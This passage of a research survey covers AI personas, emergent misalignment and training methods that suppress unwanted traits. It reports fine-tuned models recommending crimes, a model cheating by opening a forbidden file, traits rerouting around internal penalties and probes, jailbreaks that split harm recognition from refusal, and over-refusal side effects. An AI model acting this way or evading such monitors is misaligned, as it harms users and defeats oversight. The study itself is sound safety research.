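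Random controls need to differ from the proposed location only in where they are. They need to match it in the number of components and the size of the change, which the agent experiments didn't do, and in the effort spent on finding a good edit. Wang and Veitch's random heads looked useless until their edits were optimised as carefully as those for the chosen heads. The study that pruned the weights behind harmful answers did match its random controls for size.

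Predicting results in advance guards against choosing the best of many. If researchers tested each of a model's 1,152 attention heads at the 5 per cent level and none of them mattered, they would still get about 58 false discoveries. Researchers should therefore fix the component, the dose and the threshold for success before they see the test data, and preferably try the claim on a new model. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) proposes that researchers could also register a claim about mechanism along with the amount of testing it will need, which a pilot experiment can estimate, as in a clinical trial. Zavattari and colleagues kept their predictions in their own notes, so readers can't verify the timing. But because the researchers wrote the rules down first, they couldn't quietly adjust them when the results from OLMo and Phi-4 proved them wrong.

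## Where do a model's traits come from?

Researchers may know which directions or weights a trait depends on without knowing how the model acquired it. One influential view is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, good and bad, and that post-training selects one of them to answer the user. Directions for several traits do exist early in pretraining. There is less evidence that later training works by selecting a character, and researchers disagree about how far selection explains emergent misalignment.

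### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gave this view its name but credits the idea to earlier writers. To continue a novel, a speech or an argument on a forum, a model has to predict what the speaker would say next. It therefore learns to simulate many real people, fictional characters and AI systems, which the paper calls personas. Post-training refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves.

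This gives a way to predict what a training example will do. If developers train a model to give a certain answer, they should ask what sort of character would give it, because the training will make the Assistant more like that character. In the strictest version, training works like Bayesian updating. Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.99 to a careful Assistant, who writes insecure code once in 100 answers, and 0.01 to a malicious one, who writes it half the time. After one insecure answer, the weight of the malicious Assistant is

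(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34,

and after a second it is 0.96. If the user had asked for insecure code to use in a class, both characters would have supplied it and the weights would hardly have changed.

Marks and colleagues think this strict version goes further than the evidence supports. Fine-tuning may also teach new abilities, as it seems to have done when Donoway and colleagues trained small models on difficult chess puzzles. But some behaviour is hard to explain without characters from the training text. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Its post-training is unlikely to have rewarded that goal. Lu and colleagues also found a direction that separates the Assistant from less Assistant-like characters, and it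 already existed in the pretrained versions of the models.

Features that survive from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could therefore find mostly pretraining features and overestimate how much post-training reuses them.

They are also unsure whether the Assistant persona accounts for everything the finished model does. In one test, a user's message said that a coin flip would decide between a dice problem (heads) and a plan to poison a city's water supply (tails). When continuing the user's text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of the test, the pretrained model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training therefore changed what the model wrote even when it wasn't writing as the Assistant, and a change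 to the Assistant character alone wouldn't obviously explain that.

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) points out that, if the theory is right, a pretrained model should already contain all the ingredients of the later persona, which can be tested. The most direct test so far looks for those ingredients during pretraining.

### Persona vectors during pretraining

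Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors for four traits ("evil", "sycophantic", "impolite" and "humorous") from OLMo-3-7B at 17 points during pretraining, using descriptions of a character called Alex. Usable vectors appeared by 0.22 per cent of the way through. Before that, the model couldn't write coherent text that showed the traits, so the directions may have existed earlier.

The traits developed at different rates. Steering towards "evil" had reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens of pretraining, but steering towards humour barely worked even at the end. The researchers suggest that malice is simpler and more common online, while humour takes skills that the model was still learning.

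The directions also kept changing. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, though this is far above chance, since two random directions in thousands of dimensions have a similarity near zero. Early vectors could steer the finished assistant, although later ones generally had more effect. Because the early vectors partly overlapped with the final ones, they could work even if the model's representation of the trait was still crude.

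To see what post-training did, Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the pretraining vectors to the model after each later stage. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect of only the "impolite" vector. The "evil" and "sycophantic" vectors lost much of their effect only after preference training, and reinforcement learning had little further effect. It was also after preference training that Orgad and colleagues could impair this model's writing of harmful answers without relying on refusals.

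This measures how far steering can raise a trait, so it shows growing resistance to steering, not how often the trait appears without it. The "evil" vector's effect, however, seemed to increase after supervised fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute this to vectors being easier to extract from models that follow instructions, but every vector in this test came from pretraining, so that can't be the reason here.

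The study also tested Apertus-8B and found persona vectors in its earliest available version, which was 1.4 per cent of the way through pretraining. But "evil" vectors taken from versions trained on fewer than 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant, so this trait did not persist in the same way in both models. The study covered only four traits and two model families, so it's too early to assume that deception or power-seeking would follow the same course.

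An early direction for malice might also reflect only the model's ability to write about malicious people. Changing the pretraining text is a better test of whether pretraining shapes the assistant. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the text made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding more descriptions of well-behaved systems made it behave better.

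*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) taught a model the desired persona from the first token of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1 per cent on a test of the intended values, and an ordinarily pretrained model scored 49.3 per cent. Chance could explain that difference. Most of the eventual gap between the two models appeared only after post-training. Pretraining may therefore leave a disposition that has little visible effect until later training connects it to the Assistant.

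### Narrow training and broad misalignment

If post-training selects a persona, a little more training might select a different one. This is how the theory explains emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that the rate of misaligned answers was 20 per cent on eight selected questions but 6 per cent on a set of 48 fixed in advance. When the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, as one would expect from the Bayesian example.

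*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same effect with bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice did not have this effect. Subtle errors produced slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Models without safety training were about as vulnerable as those with it.

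The OpenAI researchers also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so the model had no malicious text to copy. This makes it more likely that training drew on something the model already had. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT", though such remarks aren't reliable evidence of what caused its answers.

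Narrow training can also improve a model's behaviour. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes a model trained only to be helpful and then fine-tuned on two kinds of safety example, harassment and illegal activity. The model also became safer in categories that the researchers had removed from the training data. The persona selection model predicts this, but so would any theory in which similar behaviours share representations.

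### How OpenAI found the persona features

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from a middle layer as the model processed part of its pretraining data. Their procedure, called model diffing, was as follows:

1. Run the original model and the fine-tuned model on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment, and record the average activation of every feature.
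2. Rank the features by how much their activation rose after fine-tuning, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of these features, and select those that produce the most misalignment while leaving at most 10 per cent of the answers incoherent.
4. Subtract the selected features from the misaligned models to see whether misalignment falls.
5. Read the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and use them to interpret it.

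This left ten features. The strongest, a "toxic persona" feature, activated on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o write like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several others activated on sarcasm, including passages of deliberately terrible advice.

The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a satire feature did increase factual errors. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of behaviour, so a change from one good character to one evil character is too simple an explanation. The training may have strengthened several characters or styles at once.

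When only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Wang and colleagues also found that misalignment was easy to reverse. After they fine-tuned a misaligned model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment fell to 0.1 per cent. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. Such a quick recovery would be expected if the helpful persona was still available.

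However, the choice of autoencoder limits this conclusion. It learned its features from pretraining text, so it could represent changes only in terms of those features. If fine-tuning had created a new feature, the autoencoder might have missed it or represented it as a mixture of old ones. Wang and colleagues also point out that they knew in advance what misbehaviour to look for, and that they compared models before and after only brief training.

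### Tracing persona features to web documents

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the search in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good advice in the same field, so that features for medicine or law would largely cancel out. Features for jailbreaks, manipulation, role-play and sarcasm became more active, while those for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant became less active. But most of the 200 features with the largest changes in either direction had no clear connection with alignment.

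Vetter and colleagues chose about 30 promising features per model, and a fifth of them caused misalignment when added to a well-behaved model. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3, produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on bad advice. Steering with random features from the same lists caused almost no misalignment. Wang and colleagues' approach therefore works in other models, although in Qwen the best feature caused less misalignment than fine-tuning did.

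To find out what these features respond to, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by each feature's average activation. The top documents included descriptions of villains on fan sites, accounts of coercive control, and sarcastic blog and opinion posts. The models' pretraining data isn't public, so the documents came from an open collection of similar material. The ranking shows what activates a feature in the trained model, but it can't show that the model learned the feature from those documents.

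Vetter and colleagues tested whether such documents could cause emergent misalignment. For three of the features, they selected 1,000 of the top documents and had a language model write a user prompt for each. In one version, the answer was the human-written text, cleaned up but otherwise unchanged. In another, GPT-4o-mini used the document only as inspiration for a new prompt and answer. The table shows the share of misaligned answers from the two Gemma models after fine-tuning with the same number of examples and the same learning rate.

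| Fine-tuning data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written text from the top documents | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Synthetic answers based on the top documents | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Synthetic answers based on random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

The human-written text also made 73 per cent of Gemma 2's answers and 32 per cent of Gemma 3's incoherent, so even these low rates are not clear evidence of misalignment. The synthetic answers damaged coherence less. They also worked when the documents came from the other Gemma model's feature, which suggests their effect doesn't depend on one model's peculiarities.

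Vetter and colleagues propose that fine-tuning connects a character learned in pretraining to the role of the assistant. A villain's monologue from a fan site would do this poorly because it doesn't look like an assistant's reply. Synthetic answers do, but they are also phrased like a language model's writing, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the phrasing. Human-written answers in the same format would help separate them.

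The subject of the documents mattered too, though perhaps less than Vetter and colleagues conclude. They attribute most of the effect to the selected content, but the last two rows of the table show this only for Gemma 3. Choosing the top documents accounts for about 62 per cent of the misalignment in Gemma 3 and 40 per cent in Gemma 2.

### A subspace that exists before the bad training

If emergent misalignment depends on a character the model already represents, removing that representation during fine-tuning should prevent the misalignment, and adding the representation to a model that hasn't had this fine-tuning should cause it. In July 2026, Nadaf tried both in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

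Ordinary persona vectors come from answers with different wording, so they can reflect differences in wording as well as in persona. Nadaf's extraction method avoided this by having the model read the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Any difference in the activations over the answer therefore had to come from the description of the speaker. For each of four fields (medicine, finance, sport and code), Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference.

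The four sets of persona directions overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random directions. Directions for writing style overlapped even more between fields, at 0.80. But about 82 per cent of what the persona directions had in common lay outside the style directions, so style doesn't account for most of their overlap.

Nadaf then ablated the shared subspace at three layers, removing all of its directions at once.

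| Intervention | Persona subspace | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Removed throughout fine-tuning on bad advice | Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% misaligned |
| Removed only when the fine-tuned model answered | Misalignment fell by 36% | Almost no change |
| Added to the untouched model at increasing strength | Misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 45.4% | No misalignment |

The subspace was evidently available before fine-tuning, and adding it was enough to cause misalignment. Removing it after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the trait, so the fine-tuned model seems to have had other ways of expressing the trait, although the intervention may have been too weak.

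The perfect result during training is less impressive because the model also failed to learn to give the bad advice, with its score for the trained behaviour falling from 0.90 to zero. Removing the subspace may have stopped the model from taking on any bad character, whereas the pruning experiments prevented much of the spread and left the narrow behaviour in place. Nadaf's random control also removed the same number of directions but did not match how much of the model's activity lay along them, so removing a heavily used subspace could disrupt training for reasons that have little to do with personas.

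One of Nadaf's results goes against the persona selection model. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, while those trained on the same code presented as educational material did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time. If the intention implied by the code were decisive, the models trained on insecure code should have had the higher rate. The first training step on insecure code did favour misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on educational code, but a first step on harmless chat favoured them more than either. These rates are low and come from one model, but they show that the contrast Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o isn't universal.

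It's also uncertain when the subspace formed. Nadaf extracted it from a model that had already been through post-training, so it existed before the training on bad advice but not necessarily before the model became an assistant. The OLMo study covers that earlier period, but for ordinary persona vectors. Nobody has yet followed one structure in one model from early pretraining to emergent misalignment.

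### Persona-model collapse

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) argues that harmful fine-tuning selects a darker character and also damages the model's ability to represent different characters and keep each one consistent. A model that had only switched characters could still play its old ones well, whereas a model with this damage would play all of them badly.

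Costa and Vicente tested this with four large models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, and fine-tuned each one on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. The models played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora, and rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5. They answered every statement ten times in each role. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Measure | Original | Secure code | Insecure code |
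|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at either end of the scale (0 or 5) | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Cases in which repeated answers differed by at least 4 points, out of 3,000 | 0 | 2 | 109 |
| Alignment score in ordinary conversation, out of 100 | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |

All four models gave more extreme and less stable answers after training on insecure code, but much of the instability also appeared after training on secure code. Costa and Vicente measured consistency as the inverse of the typical spread between repeated answers. It fell by 75 per cent on average with insecure code and by 60 per cent with secure code. The models trained on insecure code didn't do detectably worse on a knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a task that required the same kind of one-number reply, so general confusion about the instructions doesn't explain GPT-4o's answers.

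The characters' average answers moved further apart, although one might expect collapse to make them more alike. Costa and Vicente attribute this to the shift to extreme ratings, which widens the differences between characters even as each one loses nuance. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because the theory could probably also explain characters becoming more similar.

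Their evidence from inside a model is more specific. They recorded Qwen3-235B's activations for 1,000 characters and calculated the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where each λ is the variance along one of the main axes of difference between the characters. With variances of 1 and 1, the ratio is 2, because the characters differ equally along two directions. With variances of 1.8 and 0.2, it is about 1.2, because most of the difference lies along one. Moving all the characters the same distance towards malice wouldn't change the ratio at all.

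After training on insecure code, the ratio at the final layer was 10.5 per cent lower than in the original model. This fall was about 7 percentage points larger than the one after training on secure code, but averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a percentage point. The analysis also covers only one model, with one training run of each kind, and even training on secure code cut that model's coherence score from 98.8 to 45.6. Damage to the representation of characters is plausible in this model, but the evidence that it is a general cause of emergent misalignment is weak.

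### Separating selection from collapse

Costa and Vicente accept that selection and collapse can happen together, but argue that selection alone isn't enough. They compared the misaligned models' moral ratings with those of the original models playing toxic characters. The toxic characters rated care and fairness low, while the misaligned models still rated both high. This is evidence against selection of the particular characters tested, but the features Wang and colleagues found suggest that the selected persona could be sarcastic, or a mixture of several personas.

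*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) raises a different difficulty for selection. According to Costa and Vicente, it found that the distance between a prompt and the fine-tuning data in the model's representations before fine-tuning predicts how harmful the model's answers will be after fine-tuning. Distance and harm were related differently when researchers instead told a model to be evil. If fine-tuning had caused a general switch to an evil persona, the two patterns should have been similar.

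Existing methods could provide better tests. Researchers could add Nadaf's subspace to an untouched model and give it the role-play questionnaire to see whether misalignment can occur while other characters remain nuanced and consistent. They could also give the questionnaire to a model realigned by Wang and colleagues' short retraining. If its role-play had recovered along with its ordinary answers, the model probably never lost the ability to represent characters; otherwise, some of the damage remained. Measuring both role-play and misalignment throughout fine-tuning would show whether role-play deteriorates first, as it should if collapse causes misalignment.

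Costa and Vicente propose training a model on harmful examples while penalising any change in how it answers as other characters. If the Assistant still became misaligned, but the model's answers as new characters and to new questions did not deteriorate, this would show that selection can occur without collapse. If the misalignment disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because the penalty might also have prevented the Assistant from taking on a darker persona. Applying an equally strong penalty to changes in an unrelated ability would help show whether protecting the other characters had made the difference.

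## Can training be kept from instilling unwanted traits?

Developers can often keep fine-tuning from giving a model an unwanted trait, at least in short training runs and when they know which trait to look for. Most methods weaken the trait without eliminating it, and several have side effects. The methods differ mainly in which part of training they change.

| Method | What developers change | What they need first |
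|---|---|---|
| Preventative steering | The activations during fine-tuning | A vector for the trait |
| Inoculation prompting | The prompts in the training examples | An instruction that brings out the trait |
| Internal penalty | The loss or the reward | Features or directions linked to the trait |
| Vector-steered policy optimisation (VSPO) | The answers the model learns from, and their rewards | A vector for the trait |
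| Harmfulness-and-refusal coupling (HARC) | The loss, so that two internal signals rise together | Directions for harmfulness and refusal |
| Gradient routing | The weights that each example can update | Labels for some of the bad examples |

### Supplying the trait from outside

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights because its predictions differ from the training examples. If the model gives the next token of an example a probability p, training pushes that token's logit up in proportion to

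1 − p.

Suppose a model is being trained on sycophantic examples, and the next word in one of them is "Absolutely", which the model gives a probability of 0.1. Training pushes the word's score up in proportion to 1 minus its probability, so the push is 0.9. In preventative steering, developers add the sycophancy vector to the residual stream during training. If this raises the probability to 0.9, the push falls to 0.1, and training changes the weights much less. When the developers remove the vector after training, the model should be about as sycophantic as it was before training.

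The result depends on the strength of the vector. Suppose fitting the training examples requires a reading of 10 along the sycophancy direction, and the original model's reading is 2. Without steering, changes to the weights have to supply the other 8. If the vector supplies 5, the weights learn the remaining 3, and the model ends at 5 once the vector is removed. If the vector supplies 12, the weights learn −4, and the model ends at −2, less sycophantic than it was before training. Real models are less predictable than this, and as Nadaf notes, steering against a trait at one layer doesn't always keep a model from acquiring it.

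### An audit of preventative steering

In 2025 Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved accuracy on MMLU. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether it also preserved refusals. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers while adding the vector for the same trait, with coefficients from 0 to 3. They then measured compliance with harmful requests using HarmBench, StrongREJECT and the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The table gives the share of HarmBench attacks that succeeded.

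| Trait | Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, coefficient 3 | Trait score, coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

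Steering during fine-tuning only partly prevented the unwanted traits. Without steering, fine-tuning raised trait scores from 4–34 per cent to 89–100 per cent, and in five of the six cases more than half of that increase remained at the highest steering coefficient. The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the fall in attack success came at coefficients up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96 per cent. MMLU and coherence scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the change in refusals.

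These results don't establish that the hallucination vector makes models safer. Without steering, the models trained on hallucinated answers complied with 61 to 91 per cent of the HarmBench attacks, compared with 8 to 48 per cent for those trained on sycophantic answers. The hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal, and steering may only have limited that damage. For the original models, Tang and colleagues measured only trait expression and coherence, so their results don't show whether the steered models refused more often than the originals. They also didn't try a random vector of the same length, which might have disrupted the harmful part of the training just as well.

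The sycophancy results are small and conflicting. In Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench results did not change, StrongREJECT fell from 67 to 61 per cent, and compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42 to 59 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run, so changes of a few points may be noise. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's preference for particular animals shifted during fine-tuning even when the data favoured none of them. Repeated runs on neutral data would show how much of the change in the audit is unrelated to steering.

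### Asking for the trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting uses an instruction instead of a vector. In one experiment, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems with answers in capitalized Spanish. They put "You always speak in Spanish" at the start of every training example and left it out after training. The model then answered new questions in English, but often still in capitals. Because the instruction already made Spanish likely, training did little to strengthen the model's general tendency to answer in Spanish.

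The method also works against emergent misalignment. Training with an instruction that described the model as malicious and evil greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each. One dataset contained only odd tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats such answers as a sign of ill intent, and that the instruction accounts for this intent.

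The effect of an inoculation prompt depends on its meaning. For models trained on insecure code, a prompt about subtle errors in the code worked, but a closely matched prompt that didn't mention errors did not. In another experiment, a model first learned to associate invented characters with Spanish or capital letters. A prompt that relied on this association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it. This is good evidence that the prompt has to bring out the trait during training.

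However, inoculated models can still show the trait under some conditions. The prompt "You write insecure code" brought out broad misalignment in the inoculated code models, although it wasn't used in their training and contains no request for malice. Tan and colleagues also think presenting insecure code as teaching material works as a kind of inoculation. That fits the original GPT-4o result but not Nadaf's contrary result in Qwen2.5-14B.

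### Penalising features during fine-tuning

Developers can also leave the examples as they are and penalise internal changes that accompany the trait. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this for emergent misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B. Much as the OpenAI researchers had done with GPT-4o, they compared the original model with a copy fine-tuned on bad financial advice, and kept 20 SAE features at layer 20 that could both cause and reduce misalignment. They then fine-tuned the original model again with the loss

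L = L(task) + λ Σ max(0, z − z₀)².

Here z is a feature's activation in the model during training, and z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model. The loss averages the penalty over the answer's tokens. If z₀ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.09 when z rises to 0.8 and zero when z falls to 0.3. For features that weaken as misalignment grows, z and z₀ are swapped, so the penalty applies when z falls below z₀.

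With λ at 1,000, misaligned answers fell from 40 to 21 per cent with almost no loss of coherence. At 100,000 they fell to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of the answers were incoherent. Penalising the same 20 features also worked with other fine-tuning data, such as bad medical, legal or career advice. Across six kinds of data, an intermediate penalty reduced misalignment by 93 per cent on average and learning of the narrow task by about 4 per cent. Penalising random features had little or no effect.

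In these tests, the penalty gave a better balance between preventing misalignment and learning the task than preventative steering or inoculation prompting. But it relied on a model that the researchers had deliberately misaligned, so it can't guard against a failure that nobody has yet produced. Its effectiveness may also depend on the type of fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used LoRA, and *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that LoRA moved Qwen2.5 models towards a misalignment direction while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. A penalty on movement towards that direction would do nothing during full fine-tuning of those models.

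### How a trait gets around a penalty

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more than one pass through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. They considered three explanations:

- The penalised features might have changed their meaning. The SAE still reconstructed the activations well, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.
- Layers after the penalised one might have learned to produce misalignment by themselves. But misalignment also returned when the researchers froze all the later layers.
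- Earlier layers might have learned to express misalignment through other features at layer 20. When the researchers replaced the activations at that layer with the original model's as it wrote each token, misalignment disappeared. They also found new features there that could control it, and penalising these along with the first 20 kept misalignment lower.

The third explanation therefore fits best. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, show with a simple linear model why such rerouting should be expected. The model computes

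ŷ = w·(PWx),

where W encodes the input x, P removes the direction that originally carried an unwanted concept, and w reads out the answer. If x꜀ is the concept and δ the error in the answer, training changes the weights W꜀ that encode the concept at the rate

−(Pw) E[δx꜀].

Just after the removal, the average E[δx꜀] is −β, where β measures how useful the concept is for the task. The new encoding therefore starts to grow at a rate of βPw. For example, if P removes the first of two coordinates, w is (1, 1) and β is 0.5, the concept grows back at a rate of (0, 0.5), along the second coordinate, which the model already uses.

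Training pushes a model to encode an unwanted concept as long as the concept helps it fit the data. Preventative steering and inoculation prompting try to reduce this pressure, whereas a penalty on one representation of the concept leaves the model under pressure to encode it elsewhere. In an image classifier that had learned to recognise birds by their backgrounds, penalising a fixed background direction caused the model to represent the background along a different direction. One remedy is to keep locating the concept during training. Recomputing the classifier's background direction every 50 training steps raised accuracy on the hardest group of images from about 85 to 95 per cent.

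A concept can also stay in the same layer in a form that no linear probe can read. For example, the activations might be (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when a concept is present, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is absent. Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, but the product of the two coordinates is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. Something similar happened when Fel and colleagues used a method that equalises the group averages at one layer of the image classifier. At that layer, a newly trained linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.59, while a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could read the background again.

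*A balloon effect* (2026) describes a related problem in which one model passes a hidden trait to another through its outputs. When researchers banned one channel, the trait passed through a different one. Cutting an internal pathway that writes the trait into the output halved the transfer, but the researchers tried this with only one pair of traits in one model.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

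Training data can instil a trait that almost none of its examples seem to show. Sycophancy rises sharply when OLMo 3 goes through preference training. Fel and colleagues measured this by asking the model factual questions, telling it that its answers were wrong, and counting how often it changed them. Yet a judge model classified less than 1 per cent of the training answers as sycophantic, with a higher rate among the rejected answers than the preferred ones.

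The likely cause is how the developers built the data. Most preferred answers came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and most rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. The larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic, and OLMo may have learned the general difference between the two. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the same stage made OLMo harder to steer towards sycophancy, so a model can become more resistant to a steering vector while showing the trait more often.

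Fel and colleagues penalised the model's reliance on the sycophancy direction v when it favoured one answer over another. If s is the margin of preference and z the activation, their most successful penalty was the average square of

ν = (∇s · v)(z · v).

The first factor is how much the margin would change if the activation moved along v, and the second is the activation's reading along v. If the factors are 0.3 and 2, ν is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.36. If sycophancy doesn't affect the preference, the first factor is zero, and the model can represent sycophancy without penalty.

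Fel and colleagues' penalty kept sycophancy close to its level before preference training while preserving nearly all the gains on six benchmarks. It also worked in OLMo models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Preventative steering did moderately well. Filtering the data, changing the rewards and inoculation prompting did no better than training the model less. Fel and colleagues suspect that these methods need a visible sign of the trait in the examples. Several other versions of their penalty also failed, so the choice of formula matters a great deal.

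### Changing the reward

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proposes subtracting an internal trait score from the reward during reinforcement learning. Fel and colleagues tested this on an arithmetic game in which a forbidden file contained the target number. Under ordinary training, Qwen3.5-9B went from opening the file in about 15 per cent of attempts to doing so every time. When they subtracted a probe's score for forbidden behaviour from the reward, the model almost stopped opening the file and solved 96 to 98 per cent of the problems honestly.

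The probe remained fairly reliable only if training couldn't directly adjust the activations to lower the probe's score. When it could, the probe's accuracy on a fixed set of answers fell from 98 to 57 per cent. Otherwise, accuracy stayed between 87 and 90 per cent. A newly trained probe reached at least 97 per cent in every case, so the activations still contained the information. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* likewise warns that a trait's direction may rotate during training, and recommends rechecking such scores at each stage.

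Using an internal score as the whole reward had worse side effects. In Mistral-7B, it lowered the harmfulness of answers to harmful requests from 0.70 to 0.01 out of 1, but the share of harmless borderline questions the model answered also fell, from 98 to 80 per cent. With much longer training, the answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still scored as harmless.

Reward penalties also can't teach a good behaviour that the model almost never shows, because there is nothing to reward. Vector-steered policy optimisation, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, introduced, uses steering to produce examples of it. For each question, the model writes answers under several steering coefficients α, such as −0.3, 0 and 0.3, and each answer earns

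r = r₀ + kα,

where r₀ is the reward for a correct answer and k sets the weight of the behaviour. If r₀ and k are both 1, a correct answer earns 1.3 when steered towards the behaviour and 0.7 when steered away from it. Training then makes the unsteered model more likely to write the high-scoring answers.

Preventative steering and VSPO both add a vector during training, but for opposite purposes. VSPO updates the model without the vector, so the weights have to learn what the vector supplied. A developer who wanted to remove a trait could therefore reward answers steered away from it.

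The researchers tested VSPO on expert explanations, expressions of confidence, verbosity and resistance to misleading context. They report better control than with reward shaping alone, and equal or better accuracy. Only resistance to misleading context is close to an alignment problem such as sycophancy. VSPO also rewards the coefficient without checking whether steering had the intended effect. Training would therefore reward the wrong behaviour on questions where a vector backfires, which were about a third of the questions in tests by Braun and colleagues.

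### Connecting recognition of harm to refusal

Attackers can break the connection between a model's representation of harmfulness and its refusal, and *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to strengthen it. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and *HARC* reports that prompts designed to get past refusals exploit this separation. A prompt that told the model to play an unrestricted character suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal intact, while one that disguised requests as code suppressed both. Even when a prompt hid the harm, the harmfulness signal often returned as the model wrote its answer.

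HARC therefore trains the model on both directions, in the prompt and in the first 32 tokens of the answer. For a harmful request, the loss is

max(0, m − p₁) + max(0, m − p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the cosine similarities of the activations with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and m is the target. If m is 0.5 and the readings are 0.6 and 0.1, the loss is 0.4, all from the missing refusal signal. For harmless requests, training pushes any positive readings towards zero. Further terms teach the model to write refusals and keep its answers to ordinary requests close to the original's. Every 200 steps, the researchers update the directions to follow changes in the model.

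| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks that succeeded | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless requests refused | Qwen2.5-7B: attacks that succeeded | Qwen2.5-7B: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
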